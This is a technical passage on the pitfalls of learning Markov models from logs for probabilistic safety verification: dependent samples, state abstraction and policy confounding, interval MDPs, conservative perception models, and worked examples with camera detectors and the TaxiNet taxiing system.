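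Dependence matters more for which quantity the interval covers. T_ω is an average over the concrete states that one run visited, so it can differ from the long-run average. In the four-state chain, half of all departures from A lead to B in the long run. For long logs, an ordinary 95% interval contains T_ω about 95% of the time but contains the long-run value of 0.5 only about 89% of the time. If the chain's probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, successive outcomes would be much more alike, and coverage of the long-run value would fall to about 35%.

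The 95% interval for the camera's miss rate, 0.0575 to 0.0605, was calculated as if the 100,000 frames were sampled independently, but cars record whole drives. If the frames came from 1,000 drives of 100 frames each, the number of dark drives would typically vary between about 81 and 119, and the observed miss rate between about 0.050 and 0.068. That range is six times as wide as the interval, with the same number of frames.

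### A penalty that data cannot remove

Starre and colleagues apply their inequality to R-MAX, Brafman and Tennenholtz's 2002 algorithm that learns a model while acting on it. R-MAX starts by assuming that every state and action yields the maximum reward, which encourages the agent to try whatever it hasn't tried yet. Once it has enough samples of a state and action, it replaces the optimistic assumption with the observed frequencies and plans again.

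The theorem for merged states requires a state map with two limits on the differences inside each abstract state. For any action, two members may differ by at most η_T in the probability of moving to each abstract state, and by at most η_R in reward. Let T be the number of steps that an optimal policy needs for its expected average reward to come within ε of its long-run value, and let Opt be the best expected average reward over T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then reaches an expected average reward of at least

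Opt − 3g − 2ε, where g = T · η_R + ½ · T(T − 1) · η_T · k.

The number of steps it needs is polynomial in k, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. Without merging, the guarantee is Opt − 2ε, but the number of steps depends on the number of concrete states, which may be very large.

More data allows a smaller ε, but g doesn't depend on the number of samples. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, T is 10, there are three abstract states and η_R is 0. If η_T is 0.001, the penalty 3g is about 0.4. If η_T is 0.01, the penalty is about 4, which is more than any possible average reward, so the guarantee is vacuous. In the four-state chain, η_T is 0.2, which is 20 times larger still.

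The theorem also takes η_T as given. Starre and colleagues use small η_T and η_R to formally define when a state is "Markovian enough". This definition is useful, but the engineer still has to find out whether a particular state map meets it. The result concerns rewards, so it doesn't directly bound the probability of an unsafe event.

Despite its penalty, merging has the statistical benefit of giving each count more data, which helps most when the differences between the pooled situations are small. In later work on learning with hidden state, Starre, Katt and colleagues (2025) found in *Abstraction for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* that abstraction improved performance even with a fixed number of simulations, because it gave greater statistical strength.

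### When the certified policy goes somewhere else

So far, the guarantee has covered the same policy that produced the data. If the two policies differ, the error can be much larger. In an invented example, a software agent sometimes deletes folders, and its model has an abstract state "about to delete". The agent deletes the wrong files with probability 0.2 if it hasn't first listed the folder's contents, and never if it has. The model doesn't record whether the agent listed them.

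The logging policy skips the listing on 5% of visits to this state, while a faster policy that the developer wants to certify skips it on 60%.

| | Share of visits without a listing | Failure probability per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy, and so the learned model | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 |
| Certified policy | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12 |

With 100,000 independent visits, the 95% interval around the learned value runs from about 0.0094 to 0.0106. The learned value is accurate for the logging policy, but the certified policy fails 12 times as often.

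This undermines one of the main reasons for learning an MDP, which is to answer questions about policies that nobody has run. A model checker searching for the worst or best policy uses the same transition probabilities for every candidate. If those probabilities come from merged states, they depend partly on the logging policy, so the computed "worst case over all policies" may not cover the policies that most often reach the dangerous members of a merged state.

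Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this kind of dependence policy confounding. In their definition, a policy π confounds a state map if, for some states and some action, the rewards differ or

Pr^π(s′ | s, a) ≠ Pr^π(s′ | do(s), a).

The left side is the probability of s′ in the situations that π brings about. On the right, do(s) means setting the recorded variables to the values that define s and considering every concrete state that has those values, including states that π never visits.

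Suau and colleagues' main example is a T-shaped maze with two exits. At the start, an agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which exit gives a reward. A trained agent takes one path after green and another after purple, so from the second step on, its position alone predicts whether it will reach the correct exit. A state map that drops the signal is therefore Markovian on every run of this policy. They then tested the agents in a maze with ice that pushed them from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from runs of its current policy, could no longer choose the correct exit.

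Broader data helped, but not always. DQN, an algorithm that reuses experience from earlier policies, did well on the ice when it kept the last 100,000 steps, but its performance fell when it kept only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the failure in this maze. In another task, where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door, random actions weren't enough.

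These experiments use small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic systems. *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites five other studies that report evidence of policy confounding. The grid-world experiments also concern what neural networks learn to ignore, whereas an engineer who builds a Markov model may drop the variable by hand, with the same consequence for the transition counts.

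For continuous systems, Biçer and colleagues bound the effect of the mismatch on the best achievable discounted long-run cost. They take two points in the same grid cell, one drawn from the visits of the logging policy and the other from the visits of the policy under evaluation. The error is at most a constant times the average distance between such points, for the evaluated policy that makes this average largest. Smaller cells therefore reduce the dependence on the logging policy. The constant depends on how quickly the system's behavior changes across the state space, so the engineer has to know a limit on that rate. The bound also requires the grid to include every relevant variable, so it would not cover a model that leaves out the listing.

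### Collecting the logs and checking them

Many separate runs with independently drawn starting conditions protect against dependence if the statistics treat each run as one unit. The engineer can use one randomly chosen visit from each run, or calculate the frequency in each run and base the interval on how much the runs differ. Both methods give wider intervals than treating every step as a fresh sample, as they would for the camera's 1,000 drives. A simulator that can start in any concrete state also gives independent samples, but the engineer then chooses the weights by deciding how often to start in each state.

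The most direct way to fix a policy mismatch is to collect data while running the policy being certified. In the deletion example, this would give the correct value of 0.12. Running that policy may be too dangerous outside a simulator or sandbox, and doing so doesn't fix every error. In the camera example, the frames had the right weights for a randomly chosen frame, but the crash bound was still far too low.

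Mixing policies or adding random actions to the data collection covers situations that a single policy rarely reaches, but the pooled counts may then weight those situations in proportions that match no policy of interest. If each policy produced half of the logged visits to "about to delete", the learned failure probability would be 0.065, about half of the certified policy's true probability. It is better to record which policy produced each run and keep the counts separate.

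Logs that keep the order of events and identify each run and its policy can reveal both problems. Sorting the departures from a state by what happened on the previous visit can expose dependence. In the four-state chain, B follows B with probability 0.6 and follows C with probability 0.4, and a few hundred visits would usually reveal the difference. Comparing whole runs can show dependence even more clearly. A drive of 100 frames would have about one miss in bright light and about 50 in the dark, whereas independent misses at the pooled rate of 0.059 would give most drives between 1 and 11 misses.

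An engineer can check for policy dependence by estimating the same transition separately for each policy. In 100 visits under the faster policy, the agent would delete the wrong files about 12 times, while the model predicts one. If only one policy is available, the engineer can compare different starting conditions or different routes into the state. Any real difference between two groups of visits also gives a lower bound on η_T, because both estimates are averages over members of the same abstract state, and two averages can't differ by more than the two most different members.

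Finding no difference between the members of a merged state in the logs does not limit how large the difference could be. In the T-shaped maze, the trained agent never takes the green path after a purple signal, so position and signal never disagree in its logs, and no way of sorting them would show that the signal matters. A bound that holds for every possible weighting of the members would not depend on the logged visits, but it needs a limit on how different the members can be. For the deletion example, that would mean assuming a failure probability of 0.2 on every visit.

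## Covering the differences inside an abstract state

Assuming a failure probability of 0.2 on every visit to "about to delete" gives a loose upper bound on the risk of both policies. An interval MDP can bound risk this way across a whole model if its intervals cover more than sampling error. For the abstraction to be sound, each interval must contain the transition probability of every concrete state in the group, including states that rarely or never appear in the logs, and not just the average over logged visits.

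Fecher, Leucker and Wolf, in *Don't Know in Probabilistic Systems*, define such intervals for a Markov chain with known probabilities. For two groups A and B, the interval for moving from A to B runs from

min P(x, B) to max P(x, B), over all concrete states x in A,

where P(x, B) is the total probability of moving from x to any member of B. One group in their example has two members. The first moves to a certain other group with probability 1/4 and the second never does, so the interval is [0, 1/4]. If the members satisfy the lumpability condition, the minimum equals the maximum and the interval shrinks to a point.

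### Why the worst case bounds the real risk

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove by induction on the number of steps that the worst case of such an interval MDP is a valid bound. Let v_k(x) be the real probability of reaching a bad state within k steps from concrete state x, and let u_k(s) be the worst-case value that the checker computes for abstract state s. Then v_k(x) ≤ u_k(s) for every x in s.

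With no steps left, v_0(x) is 1 if x is bad and 0 otherwise. In the model, s is bad if any of its members is bad, so u_0(s) is 1 whenever v_0(x) is 1 for some x in s. A bad abstract state keeps the value 1 for every k, so we only need to consider abstract states that are not bad.

Now suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps. From x, the system moves into each group s′ with total probability P(x, s′), and wherever in s′ it lands, the remaining risk is at most u_{k−1}(s′). Therefore

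v_k(x) ≤ Σ P(x, s′) · u_{k−1}(s′) ≤ u_k(s), summing over all s′.

The second inequality holds because the numbers P(x, s′) add up to 1 and each lies inside its interval, so they are one of the choices over which the checker maximizes. Since the claim holds for every k, it also holds for an unlimited horizon.

Bacci and Parker's printed proof differs at this last point because it takes the upper end of every interval at once. These upper ends can add up to more than 1, which the model doesn't allow. Using the real state's probabilities repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

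The argument holds regardless of how often the logs visited x. It doesn't require the grouped process to be Markov, because the checker may use different probabilities on each visit to s. In an MDP, the same reasoning applies to each action separately. If the policy reacts to details that the abstract state omits, the checker must also assume the worst action, or the intervals must cover the different ways the policy behaves inside the group. Bacci and Parker use the second approach because they verify neural networks that choose actions at random, with probabilities that vary from one concrete state to another.

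### "Don't know" as an answer

A model with exact probabilities always gives a yes or a no, even when the answer is wrong, as with the camera chain. An interval model has a lowest and a highest value, so Fecher and colleagues allow a third answer. For the requirement "the crash probability is at most p":

- the answer is yes if the highest value is at most p;
- it is no if the lowest value is above p;
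- otherwise it is "don't know".

Labels work the same way. A group is labeled "unsafe" if all its members are unsafe, and "don't know" if it has both safe and unsafe members. Fecher and colleagues prove that every definite answer from the abstract model also holds for the original chain.

A "don't know" result can come from too little data or from abstract states that are too coarse. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, separate these causes in a small two-dimensional example. They look for regions from which a system has at least a 0.95 probability of reaching a target without first entering a forbidden area. As they increase the data from 100 to 500 and then 2,000 points, the undecided regions shrink toward those left when the equations of motion are known exactly. Those last regions are undecided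 because of the grid, and only smaller cells can reduce them.

Intervals can also cause a "don't know" by themselves, because they don't record how probabilities vary together. In another example from Fecher and colleagues, one member of a group moves to state u with probability 0.4 and to w with probability 0.2. The other member moves to them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. Neither member's total probability of moving to u or w exceeds 0.6. But the intervals are [0.1, 0.4] for u and [0.2, 0.3] for w, which allow a total of 0.7, so checking whether the total stays within 0.6 returns "don't know". Storing both distributions would return "yes" but make the model larger.

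### The camera again

In the camera example, each abstract state contains a bright concrete state with a miss probability of 0.01 and a dark one with a miss probability of 0.5. The sound interval for a miss is therefore [0.01, 0.5]. Value iteration with the upper end gives an upper bound on the crash probability of 0.5 for the state with two misses, 0.25 for the state with one, and 0.125 at the start. The true crash probability from the start is 0.0125, so the bound is valid but ten times the true value.

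The lowest value is 0.01³, or one in a million. The checker returns "yes" for a limit of 0.2. It returns "don't know" for limits of 0.05 and 0.01, although the real system meets the 0.05 limit and violates the 0.01 limit.

The bound of 0.125 is loose because the intervals no longer show that only one drive in ten is dark. They allow every drive to be dark, and the checker reports the risk for that case. The bound of about 0.06 is tighter because it uses the overall miss rate of a single frame, but that rate depends on the share of dark drives in the data. If half of all drives were dark, the crash probability would be 0.0625, which exceeds the tighter bound. The bound of 0.125 holds for any share.

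The bound must also account for sampling error. If 500 of 1,000 independent dark frames are misses, the 95% interval for the miss rate in the dark runs from 0.469 to 0.531, and the upper end gives a crash bound of 0.150. The engineer can calculate this bound only after sorting the frames by light level.

### How much splitting helps

Bacci and Parker split abstract states before running the model checker to narrow their probability intervals, whereas Wang and colleagues' refinement splits a state only after finding a counterexample. Bacci and Parker sample 1,000 points in an abstract state, look for the cut that best separates high action probabilities from low ones, and split there. They repeat this until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold within a piece. The sampling only affects where the cuts go, because the limits on the action probabilities come from guaranteed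 limits on the network's outputs, which an optimization program computes.

In one of their test systems, a car follows another that travels at a constant speed, and they compute an upper bound on the probability that it hits the car in front within seven steps. With rectangular regions and a threshold of 0.5, the bound was 0.62. With eight-sided regions, a threshold of 0.33 and no merging of overlapping regions, it was 0.031. Both bounds are valid for the same policy, so the coarser model overstated the risk at least twentyfold. The tighter bound required 16,899 abstract states instead of 3,776, and 152 minutes instead of 29. Seven steps was about the longest horizon they could check within three hours.

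A loose bound of this kind can stop a safe system from being approved, but it can't lead to the approval of an unsafe one. With a learned model, the hard part is getting intervals that contain every member.

### A braking system with a learned detector

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, attempt this for a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. A neural network checks each camera image for the obstacle. If the network detects it, the controller selects no braking, light braking or full braking based on the distance and speed; otherwise, the car doesn't brake. The safety requirement is that the car never comes within 5 meters of the obstacle.

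The equations for the car's motion and its controller are known, so that part of the model needs no data. The model divides distance and speed into a grid, and each cell has a transition to every cell the car could reach from any point inside it. Only the detector is a black box, so its model is built in three steps from recorded pairs of distance and detector output.

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of data points.
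2. For each bin, count the detections and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval. The union bound sets the confidence of each interval, for example 99.5% with ten bins and an overall confidence of 95%.
3. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the detection probability at each distance, to the whole dataset. Take the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values inside the bin, then lower the bottom of the interval and raise the top by that amount.

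The third step widens the interval from step 2 to account for abstraction error. That interval covers an average, which may lie anywhere between the probabilities at the best and worst distances in the abstract state. Moving each end outward by the full difference between these two probabilities is therefore enough, whatever the visit weights are. If the average lies in the middle of the range, half the difference is enough.

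Cleaveland and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial detector with a known detection probability,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1 · (x − 35))),

where x is the distance in meters. The probability is 0.5 at 35 meters and rises as the car approaches. In the test, the car started 50 meters away at 20 meters per second.

They then used the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To collect data for the model, they drove toward the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 meters per second from about 210 meters away, which gave 181,000 data points. To estimate the true risk, they ran the complete braking system 500 times from 50 meters away at 20 meters per second. The car crashed 330 times, so with 95% confidence the probability of a safe stop is between 0.30 and 0.38.

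They compared the full method with three simpler ones. The table lists the bin widths at which each model's range of safety probabilities contained the true value or, for CARLA, the whole 95% interval.

| Detector model | Artificial detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals with enlargement | All widths | All widths |
| Confidence intervals only | Very small bins only | Small bins only |
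| Raw frequencies | Much like the row above, with narrower ranges | Never |
| Confidence band of the logistic curve | Nearly the same as using the true probabilities | Not for small bins |

The intervals without enlargement failed when the bins were wide, as expected if variation inside the bins is the cause. The raw frequencies, used in an earlier method by Badithela and colleagues, have neither intervals nor enlargement. The logistic curve did well on its own on the artificial detector because that detector follows a logistic curve exactly.

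Cleaveland and colleagues also tried adding only part of the enlargement for the artificial detector. With 70% of it, the range still contained the true value. The full enlargement was therefore more than that test needed, but the proof doesn't hold for anything less.

### Wide bins or narrow ones

Narrow bins have less variation inside them but fewer data points. They also create more intervals that could fail, so the union bound requires a higher confidence level for each one. The table below shows the trade-off for the artificial detector, assuming 100 independent images per meter over a range of 50 meters and an overall confidence of 95%. It describes a bin centered on 35 meters in which half of the images contain a detection, and it uses the true curve to calculate the enlargement.

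| Bin width | Images in the bin | Sampling error | Enlargement | Total on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 2 m | 200 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 5 m | 500 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Here, bins of about 2 meters give the narrowest intervals. With 100 times as much data, the sampling error would be about a tenth as large, so narrower bins would be better. With this method, more data reduces the abstraction error only if the engineer uses it to make the bins narrower. A model with narrower bins also takes longer to check.

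The remaining width can make the bound very loose for rare events. Suppose a crash requires ten missed detections in a row, each with a true probability of 0.05. If the upper end of the interval is 0.15, the bound is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times the true value. The CARLA test could not reveal this problem because the car crashes in two out of three runs. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their bounds as quite conservative for wide bins and leave tightening them to future work.

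### Does the curve capture the variation?

The proof assumes that, within each bin, the fitted curve changes at least as much as the real detection probability. The stated confidence doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is false. Cleaveland and colleagues say it "has been largely upheld" in their case studies, but leave its theoretical analysis open.

One way it can fail is through error in the fitted curve. Even if the real probability follows a logistic curve, the fitted one may be slightly too flat, which would make the enlargement slightly too small. With 181,000 data points, this error is probably minor.

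A bigger concern is that a logistic curve in one variable only rises or only falls, so it can't represent a dip. For example, a detector might work with probability 0.9 at most distances but only 0.3 along one meter, where a reflection hides the obstacle. In a 10-meter bin that includes this stretch, the average is 0.84. A curve fitted to the whole range would barely change across the bin, and the enlarged interval would stay far above 0.3. With 1-meter bins aligned to the stretch, the counts would show the dip. Plotting narrow bins next to the fitted curve is therefore a useful check, and small bins depend less on the curve being right.

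The CARLA results suggest that the real curve isn't logistic, since the fitted curve's confidence band missed the true values for small bins. The full method still succeeded at every bin width. It doesn't assume an exact fit, only that the size of the change in each bin is large enough, and the worst-case calculation adds some margin. But the tests used one starting distance, one speed and one obstacle, so they give little evidence about whether the assumption would hold elsewhere.

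The assumption also considers only distance. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) modeled a similar braking system in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*. They observed that successive detections are correlated, because the weather persists and the car's position changes little between images, so they made the detection probability depend on recent detections as well as distance. The 2025 model omits this history. If detections are correlated, its worst case is a valid bound only if each interval contains the detection probability after every possible sequence of earlier hits and misses. A curve fitted to distance doesn't show whether the intervals meet this condition.

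The enlargement can fail completely when a condition is missing from the data. In the camera example, the miss rate doesn't depend on distance, so the fitted curve would be nearly flat and the enlargement close to zero. The method would return almost the same crash bound as before, about 0.0002, while the true value is 0.0125.

Correlation affects the confidence intervals too. The 181,000 images come from 500 runs, and a 5-meter bin contains roughly 4,300 of them, or eight or nine from each run. If images from the same run nearly always agree within a bin, the bin provides only about as much information as 500 independent images, and its intervals should be about three times as wide.

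### Other ways to limit the differences

A fitted curve is only one source for the missing limit. The alternatives replace it with stronger knowledge about the system.

Bacci and Parker's method requires the most knowledge and no data. Its user must have the weights of the neural network that chooses the actions and know exactly how each action changes the state. It calculates the grouping and the intervals from this information without estimating anything, so the result has no confidence level. The method can't be used on most systems with a camera, because nobody can write down how the world produces the image.

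Bahmani and colleagues describe two constructions that use some data. The first, from a 2023 paper by Badings and colleagues, is for systems that move according to

next state = A · x + B · a + w,

where x is the present state, a is the action and w is random noise. The engineer must know the matrices A and B, and the noise must be independent from step to step with the same distribution everywhere. Only that distribution is unknown. Every logged step therefore provides a sample of the noise that is useful in all regions, and estimating a transition probability becomes a matter of counting how often the noise falls within a given range.

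When a robot's motion model is known, an engineer can calculate a range of transition probabilities that covers every position in an abstract state. In a simplified one-dimensional example, a robot moves 1 meter per step plus noise uniformly distributed between −1.5 and 1.5 meters. The abstract state covers positions from 0 to 1 meter, and the target region runs from 2 to 3 meters. From 0 meters, the robot reaches the target if the noise is at least 1 meter, which has probability 1/6. From 1 meter, the noise must be between 0 and 1 meter, which has probability 1/3. The probabilities for all positions in between fall within the interval [1/6, 1/3]. If the noise distribution were unknown, the engineer would estimate these probabilities from samples and widen the interval to account for sampling error.

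In the second construction, from a 2025 paper by Nazeri and colleagues, the equations of motion can be unknown and nonlinear. The engineer must instead know an upper limit on their Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Given that limit, a logged transition from one point restricts where the system can go from nearby points.

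The same idea could replace the fitted curve in the braking study. The artificial detector's probability never changes by more than 0.025 per meter, so an engineer who knew this could enlarge the interval of any 5-meter bin by 0.125 and be certain of covering the differences inside it. Such a limit has to come from physics or from the design of the system, because data can't establish it. The steepest change between logged points is only a lower bound on the limit, since a sharp dip between two points would go unnoticed.

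With enough samples, the linear construction gives each transition either a probability of exactly zero or an interval wholly above zero. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP with this property stable. The Lipschitz construction may produce intervals such as [0, 0.1], because it overestimates where the system can go. The transition may then have probability zero in the worst case. If it is the only way out of a loop, the worst case is that the system stays in the loop forever, which matters for requirements such as "the drone eventually lands". Sound merging often has the same effect, as in the interval [0, 1/4] above, where one member can make the move and the other can't.

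Bahmani and colleagues' faster algorithms require stability. They argue that models learned from data are naturally stable because every observed transition gets a positive probability, but this holds only if the model treats unobserved transitions as impossible. A Clopper–Pearson interval for an unobserved transition has a lower bound of zero and an upper bound above zero.

Jackson and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to data and provides both an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at every point. They apply it to systems whose next state is a fixed but unknown function f of the present state and action, observed with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

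|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ β · σ(x) for all x in the region of interest at once.

The engineer can therefore calculate where a whole region might go, including points with no data. If the region might land only partly inside the target region, the interval is [0, 1]. Because f is deterministic, the probabilities in the resulting model reflect uncertainty about the fit rather than randomness in the motion.

To calculate β, the engineer has to choose a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values of f at two points are related. The engineer also needs a limit on the size of the measurement noise and a limit B on the norm of f. The norm is large for functions that change quickly relative to the kernel. Jackson and colleagues propose setting B to the largest absolute value of f divided by the square root of the smallest kernel value.

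That formula is wrong in general, because a function can stay small and still change quickly. For example, a function in the space of the standard squared-exponential kernel might fall steadily from 1 to −1 across an interval whose endpoints have a kernel value of 0.9. The formula limits the norm to about 1.05, but every such function has a norm of at least √20, or about 4.5. If B is too small, the error band may be too narrow, and the transition intervals may exclude concrete states they should cover. The theorem about β still holds, but the engineer has to justify B another way.

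The calculation is also slow. For a two-dimensional nonlinear system with 2,000 data points and 16,384 cells, it took 91 hours.

Sometimes the engineer knows which states are more dangerous without knowing by how much. Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) use this knowledge to simplify the motion part of the braking model. At the same speed, a car closer to the obstacle is normally less safe, so when a cell has several possible successors, the model can drop the safer ones. The worst-case result stays valid if the ordering is right, and model checking becomes about ten times faster. The ordering isn't always right, since a slightly closer car may detect the obstacle more reliably, but the simplified models didn't overestimate safety in their experiments.

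| Source of the limit | What the engineer must know beforehand | What the data supply |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | The effect of every action and the network's weights | Nothing |
| Linear motion with unknown noise | The matrices A and B, and that the noise is independent and the same everywhere | The noise distribution |
| Lipschitz constant | An upper limit on how fast the next state changes with the present one | Sampled transitions |
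| Gaussian process | A suitable kernel, a noise limit and a valid norm limit B | The unknown function, with an error band |
| Fitted logistic curve | That the curve changes at least as much as the real probability in every bin | The average in each bin and the curve |
| Safety ordering | Which of two states is more dangerous | Nothing about the ordering |

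## Checking perception models for hidden conditions

These limits concern recorded variables, such as position or distance, but a camera's errors also depend on light and weather, which logs often omit. The effect of these hidden conditions is easiest to study in a perception model, a table of error rates that replaces a camera and the neural network that interprets its images. Researchers have built two such models for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The first pooled all the images, and the second sorted them by light.

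### From a camera to a table of error rates

TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the center line and its angle to that line, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated the probability that the plane strays more than 8 meters from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

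They divided the distance into five ranges and the angle into three, then compared the network's estimates with the true values on 11,108 images. When the plane was heading within about 12 degrees of straight, the counts for the heading were:

| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |

The network therefore recognizes a straight heading with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, and mistakes it for a left turn with probability 0.304.

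In the combined model, the table supplies an estimate for the plane's true position, the controller picks an action based on the estimate, and a motion model moves the plane. Let α(y | s) be the table's probability of estimate y in position s, g the controller and f the motion model. Then

P(s′ | s) = Σ α(y | s) over all estimates y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′.

This is an ordinary Markov chain, and its size doesn't depend on the size of the network. The table treats errors in distance and heading as independent, a simplification that Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge.

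Păsăreanu and colleagues chart the safety probabilities without listing the values. For a plane that starts on the line and runs for four steps, a hand calculation from their published model code gives probabilities of about 0.009 for leaving the taxiway and 0.017 for turning too far. They also used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the safety probabilities from the image counts. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the charted intervals lie below 0.04 for the first event and below 0.06 for the second. FACT could not go beyond four steps within two hours, but Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short horizon sufficient because the system only steers between pairs of waypoints.

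The intervals leave out transitions that never appeared in the data. For example, the network never mistook a left turn for a right turn in 2,101 images, so the model gives that error a probability of zero. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would put the upper bound at about 0.0018.

### What the stated assumptions leave out

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. The chain can be wrong even when both assumptions hold, because it also requires that, given the plane's position, an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next more likely. If the light varies between runs but stays the same within each run, the hundredth frame of a randomly chosen run has the same distribution of light as the first, but the frames within that run are not independent.

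Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. For the pooled images, the accuracy is 70%, with a narrow 95% interval of about 69% to 71% that excludes both the bright and the dark accuracy.

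These figures imply that about 43% of the images were bright. If the light lasts for a whole run and errors are otherwise independent, the network misreads the heading four times in a row with probability

0.43 × 0.0875⁴ + 0.57 × 0.4613⁴ ≈ 0.026.

With the pooled rate, the estimated probability of four misreadings in a row is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, which is a third of the correct value. For ten in a row, the estimate is about one-fortieth of the correct value.

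Persistent conditions also affect a safety feature in the 2023 study. A run-time guard checks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany wrong estimates, and 82.1% of the images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after M failures in a row it hands control to a fallback such as the pilot. In the study's calculations, the guard reduces the risk and the probability of a handover is very small. But the model assumes that each new image passes with probability 0.821, regardless of earlier failures. With M = 3, all three images then fail with probability 0.179³, or about 0.006. If the failures came entirely from lasting conditions, the second and third images would fail whenever the first did, and the probability would be 0.179.

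Păsăreanu and colleagues say their analysis is best viewed as "average-case". In the slides for the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu responds to the concern about unrepresentative data by saying that a system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a reasonable minimum, but a chain that redraws the light at every frame doesn't necessarily give the average risk over real runs. In the camera example, its figure was about 60 times lower than that average.

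### Two tables instead of one

Watson and colleagues made a separate error table for each kind of light and published the counts for four of the 15 combinations of distance and heading. "Off-center" here means between 1.6 and 4.8 meters to one side of the line.

| True position | Light | Estimate: centered, straight | Estimate: centered, left | Estimate: centered, right | Estimate: off-center, straight |
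|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered, straight | Bright | 964 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| | Dark | 499 | 621 | 14 | 13 |
| Centered, left | Bright | 4 | 233 | 0 | 2 |
| | Dark | 1 | 473 | 0 | 3 |
| Centered, right | Bright | 3 | 1 | 258 | 0 |
| | Dark | 188 | 23 | 84 | 0 |
| Off-center, straight | Bright | 45 | 39 | 3 | 475 |
| | Dark | 203 | 765 | 1 | 125 |

Darkness adds random noise, but it also biases some of the network's heading estimates to the left. In the dark, the network classifies a centered plane that is heading straight as turned left more often than as straight. A controller that uses this estimate will tend to steer right, and to do so again at the next frame. The network often classifies a plane that has turned right as heading straight, so the controller may not correct the turn. For planes that have turned left, the network's estimates are much the same in both kinds of light, so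 a comparison based only on those planes would not reveal the problem.

### Combining scenarios

In Watson and colleagues' method, a domain expert lists the relevant conditions and supplies a dataset for each. A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps. For TaxiNet, the scenarios are 20 steps of bright light and 20 steps of darkness.

The model checker summarizes each scenario once, as a matrix A and a vector b. The entry b(s) is the probability that a plane starting in position s reaches an error during the scenario. The entry A(s, s′) is the probability that it finishes in s′ without an error. For two scenarios in sequence, the total error probability is

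b₁ + A₁b₂.

The second term is the risk in the second scenario, weighted by where the first scenario leaves the plane, so the plane's position carries over when the light changes. Computing the summaries for both TaxiNet scenarios took about 80 seconds, and combining them into longer sequences takes very little extra time.

The table gives the worst-case error probability over 40 steps. In each column, the stated starting position has a probability of about 0.9 or more, and the remaining probability can fall on the worst positions.

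| Sequence | Centered and straight | Near the center | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled table throughout | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

For a plane that starts centered and straight, the risk is 18 times higher in the dark than in bright light. The pooled model's average is about right, but it hides this difference. If 43% of runs were entirely bright and 57% entirely dark, the average would be at most 0.43 × 0.030 + 0.57 × 0.551, or about 0.33, compared with the pooled model's 0.307. For a plane that starts near the center, the pooled figure is slightly too high.

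Pooling causes a much smaller error here than in the camera example because darkness is common and a plane in the dark fails often.

Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when the order of the scenarios is unknown. They look for a set of starting distributions with two properties. From any distribution in the set, every scenario has an error probability of at most ε, and the planes that avoid an error end in a distribution that is also in the set. Any sequence of k scenarios starting from the set then has an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For bright light alone, they prove the bound with ε = 0.01, which gives 0.096 for ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, ε is 0.306 and the bound for ten scenarios is 0.97, which is valid but shows little more than that the plane shouldn't taxi in the dark with this network.

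The error tables contain raw frequencies without confidence intervals, so the results don't account for estimation error. The method also assumes that the light category and the range of positions together determine the error rates. A dim evening and a dark night may both count as "dark" but have different error rates. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes in conditions to future work and say that their high error probabilities should be treated with caution because they come from simplified models of the real systems.

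### When the mix of conditions changes

In the camera example, the crash probability is 0.000001 in bright light and 0.125 in the dark. If q is the share of dark drives, the overall risk is

q × 0.125 + (1 − q) × 0.000001.

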